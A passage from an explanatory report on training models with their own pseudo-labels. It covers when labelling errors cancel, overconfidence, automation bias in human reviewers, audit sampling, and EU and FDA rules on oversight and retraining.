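Wilson and colleagues argue that the model also learns from one question how to answer others. The model uses the same parameters for all questions, and each training step combines the updates from many of them. When a step covered 64 or more questions, they found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's answer to that question, and wrong labels matter mainly if many of them push the model in the same direction.

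They compared the total change in one step under majority voting with the change that true answers would have produced. The difference comes only from questions with a wrong majority. Let *B* be the number of questions per step and *ε* the share with a wrong majority. Let *ρ*₁ measure how closely the changes from two questions with true labels line up, on average, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction, and let *ρ*₂ measure the same for the errors. If a typical error is as large as a typical correct change, the size of the misdirected part, relative to the correct change, is the square root of

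*ε* × [1 + (*ε* × *B* − 1) × *ρ*₂] / [1 + (*B* − 1) × *ρ*₁].

With 40% wrong majorities and *ρ*₁ at 0.02, close to what they measured, this gives:

| Questions per step | Unrelated errors (*ρ*₂ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the correct changes (*ρ*₂ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Unrelated errors cancel out as the number of questions grows, however many majorities are wrong, but errors that share a direction never cancel completely. On Qwen3-4B, the errors were no more aligned than the effects of a random reward. The most common answer was right on only about a third of the questions in the first training step, yet the estimated average change pointed in the same direction as with true answers. The same was true of the four other models tested, within the margin of error.

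Wilson and colleagues also tested the theory by deliberately making some of the true rewards wrong. In one version they chose these rewards at random. In the other they used a single rule for all questions, which marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. The table shows how well the resulting change lined up with the correct one, where 1 is the same direction and a negative number means that training moves the model partly backwards:

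| Wrong rewards | Chosen at random | Chosen by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(The values above 1 are due to sampling error.) Random errors in the rewards make the average change smaller without altering its direction. If a share *ε* of the rewards is wrong, the average change is 1 − 2*ε* times the size it would have if every reward were correct. For example, if 30% of the rewards are wrong, it is 40% of that size.

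Training on some problems also seemed to help Qwen3-4B on others. Of 66 hard test problems on which its majority vote had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

### When the errors stop cancelling

The theory applies when each step covers many varied questions, the labels come from the current model, and the mistakes on different questions have little in common. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail when a model has a widespread misconception or returns to the same questions until the errors build up.

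A collapse into a single answer is an extreme case of shared error. Once "0" wins the vote on many questions, they all push the model toward "0", and using more questions per step doesn't help.

The source of the labels also matters. After 20 steps, the original model's majority answers were nearly as accurate as the current model's (33% against 35%), but labels from the original model produced only 63% of the correct change, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. This supports updating the labels, although old labels protect against collapse.

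A different experiment suggests that wrong labels alone don't cause the collapse. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer and kept these labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. But ordinary Qwen models collapsed on science questions when the majority vote set the labels. The crucial difference may be that the model can change the majority vote as it trains, while the wrong labels were fixed.

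Training on true answers works better than training on majority votes, even while errors cancel. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training on majority votes, and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors also built up slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, so they don't show how long the errors keep cancelling. None of these researchers trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

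### What repeated self-training does to confidence

A model can also become overconfident without collapsing. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied a simpler procedure than majority voting. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions once each, then trained on all its own answers in two passes. The researchers tested it after each round on 600 multiple-choice questions.

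The model's accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. The original model was first calibrated by dividing its raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, so that changes in confidence could be tracked. With the same temperature after five rounds, the model's average confidence was 4.9 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

Self-training doesn't have to cause this. If a model gives "fox" 70% and "dog" 30%, and the program draws pseudo-labels at random with those probabilities, 70% of the labels will be "fox" on average. Like soft pseudo-labels, they give the model no reason to change. In symbols, the average push on the parameters is

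Σ *p*(*y*) × ∇ln *p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Two common choices upset this balance. One is to train on each sampled answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer. The other is to exclude the least likely words when generating answers. In this experiment, the program always chose the most likely word if its probability was at least 95%. The share of words chosen this way rose from 73% in the first round to 90% after five rounds, so the effect reinforced itself.

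Sumit and colleagues removed these choices and measured how much of the entropy, or uncertainty, in the model's answers survived each round. Rows marked with an asterisk come from a single run, and the others are averages of three:

| Training method | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% | +4.9 points |
| Unlikely words allowed* | 85.6% | +2.6 |
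| One pass | 94.4% | −1.7 |
| One pass, unlikely words allowed* | 100.3% | −7.3 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% | −0.3 |
| Most confident half of the answers, two passes* | 83.0% | +4.6 |

With both choices removed, entropy stayed flat, as the theory predicts, but the model became underconfident on the multiple-choice test. Stable entropy in a model's own answers therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on other questions.

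Majority voting shifts the balance between answers much more, because it always rewards the most common one. If 70% of the responses are "fox", the label is "fox" every time.

### Why a fixed threshold stops working

In the last two rows of the table, training on the most confident half of the answers made the model overconfident, while training on a random half did not. Systems with an acceptance threshold may have the same problem. This was one run, but it fits the theory, since the filter selects the answers on which the model is already most certain.

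As in FixMatch, rising confidence then lets more outputs past a fixed threshold, even if they are no more likely to be right. Sumit and colleagues largely corrected this kind of shift without new labels. After each round, they chose the temperature that returned the model's average entropy on the test questions to its original level. The calibration error was nearly as low as when they chose the temperature using the true answers.

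Changing the temperature doesn't solve the whole problem, because the model's most confident answers also became less reliable. Of the 120 most confident answers, about 16 were wrong at the start and 24 after five rounds. If a system accepted only this fifth of the answers, the error rate among them would rise from 13% to 20% at the same coverage. Going through the answers only once largely prevented this decline. Otherwise, the threshold has to become stricter, and setting it requires a new checked sample. The study did not test a threshold directly.

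When labels come from majority votes, the natural measure of confidence is the share of responses that agree. After a collapse, nearly all responses agree, so a rule that requires 90% agreement would accept a label for almost every question, and almost all of those labels would be wrong.

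## How reliable human reviewers are and what the law asks of them

Escalation and checked samples both depend on human labels, which most of the calculations so far have treated as correct. But people make mistakes, as the Serengeti volunteers did with aardwolves. They may also repeat the model's mistakes if they see its label before deciding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

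### Radiologists beside a misleading assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard description of findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

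The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the last column weights the two accuracies by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions:

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
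| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 70%. The two less experienced groups therefore did worse than the suggestions they reviewed, and the very experienced radiologists did barely better.

The study had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the drop could have come from harder images. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for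 very experienced readers, it stayed at 19.

AI can also lead readers to miss disease. In a study covered by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also paid less visual attention to these cases.

Advice from a model can still help on average. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Their estimates improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

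### Which errors reviewers catch

Whether a reviewer notices a wrong label depends partly on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves:

- Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits.
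- They caught about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's definitions.

Classifiers often escalate inputs whose correct label depends on how the categories are defined, such as a page that could be a letter or a memo. People who are good at spotting typing errors may therefore be much less reliable on these cases.

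Beck and colleagues also tested how the task's design affected the answers. Some reviewers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer figures, so their accuracy was about the same as that of the other reviewers (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

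### Does hiding the model's label help?

Hiding the model's label makes the human label independent of it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared labelling with and without GPT-4's suggestions on 200 quotes from community conversations about vaccines. Five people labelled the themes in each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, people chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 gave. When other groups saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose 81% to 87% of them.

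The suggestions changed the study's results as well as individual labels. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them. Some of the added labels may have been right, since people can overlook a theme and the task is subjective. But the average F1 score for the same GPT-4 labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the assisted labels as the standard.

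The same thing could happen to a checked sample. Suppose 8% of a model's labels above a threshold are wrong, and reviewers who see those labels fix only half of the mistakes. The measured error rate is then 4%, so the threshold passes a limit of 5%. The guarantees for automatic labelling don't protect against this, because they assume the human labels are correct.

Studies disagree on whether showing people a model's labels saves time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, and the researchers went back to showing them. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

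A compromise is to show reviewers the model's label only after they have answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method to label what a text reveals about its speaker, and the model still identified examples that people had missed. A system could then use each reviewer's first answer to measure the model's errors and the revised answer for training.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used the same order with 51 high-school students, who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The classifier that advised them was deliberately only 70% accurate. The students' accuracy, measured against the public dataset's labels, rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images again, and these three found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students'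 accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

The classifier had learned from the same public dataset, so a student who copied one of its mistakes could count as correct if the dataset contained the same mistake. But the three graders often disagreed with one another too, so their labels may not be better. Every student decided before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much deciding first helps.

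*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes showing reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of a single suggestion, which gives them a reason to examine the case themselves. This suits systems that escalate disagreements between classifiers. Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers share a bias. In an example from *JABER* (2026), an annotator prefers an answer because it is long, and a later check confirms the choice for the same reason.

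### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day and escalates 5% of them. At two minutes each, the reviews take

100,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours a day.

If each person can review for six hours a day, this takes 28 people. A change in the inputs, such as the first snow of winter appearing in wildlife camera images, could double the share of vague outputs and therefore the number of reviewers needed.

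Now suppose the team has only 100 hours a day, enough for 3,000 reviews. Another 2,000 inputs join the backlog every day, and after a month there are 60,000, or 20 days' work. The simplest way to stop this is to lower the threshold until only 3,000 inputs a day fall below it. If 2% of the labels accepted so far are wrong, and 25% of the 2,000 newly accepted ones are, the result is:

| | Enough staff | Lower threshold |
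|---|---|---|
| Reviewed per day | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Accepted per day | 95,000 | 97,000 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Accepted error rate | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The error rate rises by only half a point because the new labels are a small part of the total, but the training set receives 500 more wrong labels every day. If a wrong label costs 20 times as much as a review, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, lowering the threshold to suit the number of staff rather than the cost of a mistake saves 2,000 reviews but adds errors that cost as much as 10,000 reviews.

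The team could instead keep the threshold and spend 72 seconds on each input. But Rosbach and colleagues found that experts under time pressure relied more on the AI's estimate and made larger mistakes when they followed a wrong one. A third option is to leave 2,000 inputs a day unlabeled, which adds no wrong labels but removes difficult cases from the training set.

A shorter queue is not always a good sign, because it can also mean that retraining has made the model overconfident.

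### Random checks of accepted labels

In the example with enough staff, reviewers see 5,000 inputs a day and none of the 1,900 wrong labels that the system accepts. More reviewers would not change this, because confident errors never enter the queue. To find them, people have to check a random sample of the accepted labels, preferably without seeing the model's answer.

The size of the sample depends on the purpose. If 2% of accepted labels are wrong, the chance that *n* random labels include at least one error is 1 − 0.98^*n*. For this to reach 95%,

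*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

so people have to check 149 labels. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. But finding one error doesn't show that the rate is as high as 2%, because a sample of 149 would also contain an error 78% of the time if the rate were 1%. Other purposes need larger samples:

| Purpose, if the true error rate is 2% | Labels to check | Time at two minutes each |
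|---|---|---|
| Find at least one error, with 95% probability | 149 | 5 hours |
| Estimate the rate to within 1 point | about 750 | 25 hours |
| Distinguish it from an acceptable rate of 1% | about 900 | 30 hours |
| Estimate the rate to within half a point | about 3,000 | 100 hours |

For the third row, the team would raise an alarm if it found 15 or more errors in 900 labels. This rule catches an error rate of 2% about 80% of the time and gives a false alarm less than 5% of the time if the rate is 1%. Spread over a month, the 900 checks take an hour a day, which is small compared with the 167 hours for the queue. However, the sample then measures the month's average, so it could miss a sudden change.

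These figures assume that the checker is always right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrects for the checker's own errors, which the researchers measured by including images whose true labels they already knew. If *f* is the share of right labels that the checker calls wrong, and *m* is the share of wrong labels that the checker misses, then

true error rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

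In that study, the checker missed 29% of the wrong labels and never rejected a right one. With such a checker, a measured error rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 2.8%, and finding at least one error would take 210 checks instead of 149. False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If the same checker also rejected 1% of right labels, a measured rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 1.4%.

### RVL-CDIP: an audit of 400,000 labels

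An audit of the well-known RVL-CDIP dataset shows that a model's confidence can be a poor substitute for human checks. The dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original labels probably came from staff at the library that held the documents. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven students check every page over about two years. The project lead reviewed each label that the students rejected or were unsure about.

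About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including pages that fitted none of the categories or more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many of the errors followed a pattern; for example, 84% of the "letter" pages that received a new label were memos.

Models trained on the dataset learned these patterns. The audit changed the labels of 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3, one of the most accurate models, gave 75.8% of them the old, wrong label and 15.7% the corrected one. It had not trained on these pages, but it had trained on many similar ones with the same kind of mistake. Lawyers had also stamped most pages with identification numbers, and documents with nearby numbers tend to have the same label. Models used these stamps to reproduce the original label even when a page's content didn't support it.

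Larson and Leach then tried to find the errors automatically with confident learning, which looks for labels that contradict a model's predicted probabilities. They used eleven models trained on the original labels. The audit had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and it found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models. A model that has learned a labeling mistake predicts the same wrong label, so the method can't detect the error.

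The method is still useful for choosing which labels to correct first. Between 40% and 57% of the pages it flagged had a bad label, compared with 11.8% of all test pages. But it can't measure how many bad labels there are. A random sample gave a much closer estimate. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 16,000 training pages and put the error rate at 9.8%, while the full audit found 10.45% in the same part of the dataset. They suggest that the sample was slightly low because people notice some patterns only after seeing a whole category.

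The mistakes did more harm than accuracy on the original test set suggested. Measured against that set's labels, LayoutLMv3 was 94.8% accurate. On 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, it was 83.7% accurate, and training on the corrected labels raised this to 97.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from handwritten pages. People made these labeling mistakes, but a self-training system that accepted pseudo-labels with a similar pattern of errors would have the same problem.

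### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The rules would not cover an ordinary wildlife classifier.

Article 14 requires companies to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other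 physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for reviewers, a time per case or a share of outputs that people must check. It also doesn't specify whether reviewers should decide before they see the system's answer. A company could satisfy the wording on automation bias with a warning and some training, although being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

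Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Companies must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any that remain. Self-training on new pseudo-labels is a clear example of such a loop. The paragraph doesn't limit the error rate or require random checks, so it leaves open whether a confidence threshold would be enough.

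That part of Article 15(4) does not cover a model that trains on its own labels before release and then stays fixed. Article 10 applies instead and requires the training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

None of these requirements is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Cooley, this amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay was meant to allow time for the technical standards and other support that companies need to apply the rules. Those standards may resolve some of the open questions about how to test human oversight.

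### Pre-approved changes to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a medical device. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change, which would make regular retraining slow. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. They can then make those changes without a new application, as long as they follow the plan.

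The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a mammography system every year on images from new hospitals. The plan would state how accurate each new version must be on a separate set of test images, and a version that fell short would not replace the old one. The wolf-detection system ShadowWolf has a similar rule, but a regulator would review the manufacturer's test beforehand.

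The EU's rule on feedback loops identifies a risk but lets the company choose the method for addressing it, while a plan submitted to the FDA commits the manufacturer to a particular test. But submitting a plan is optional, and the guidance is not binding. The FDA judges each proposal separately and sets no general limit on wrong pseudo-labels or fixed number of test cases.

Such a test may also be less useful if the radiologists who labelled the images saw the old model's answers while they worked. Some of that model's mistakes could then be in the test labels, and a new model that repeats them would score higher than one that avoids them.
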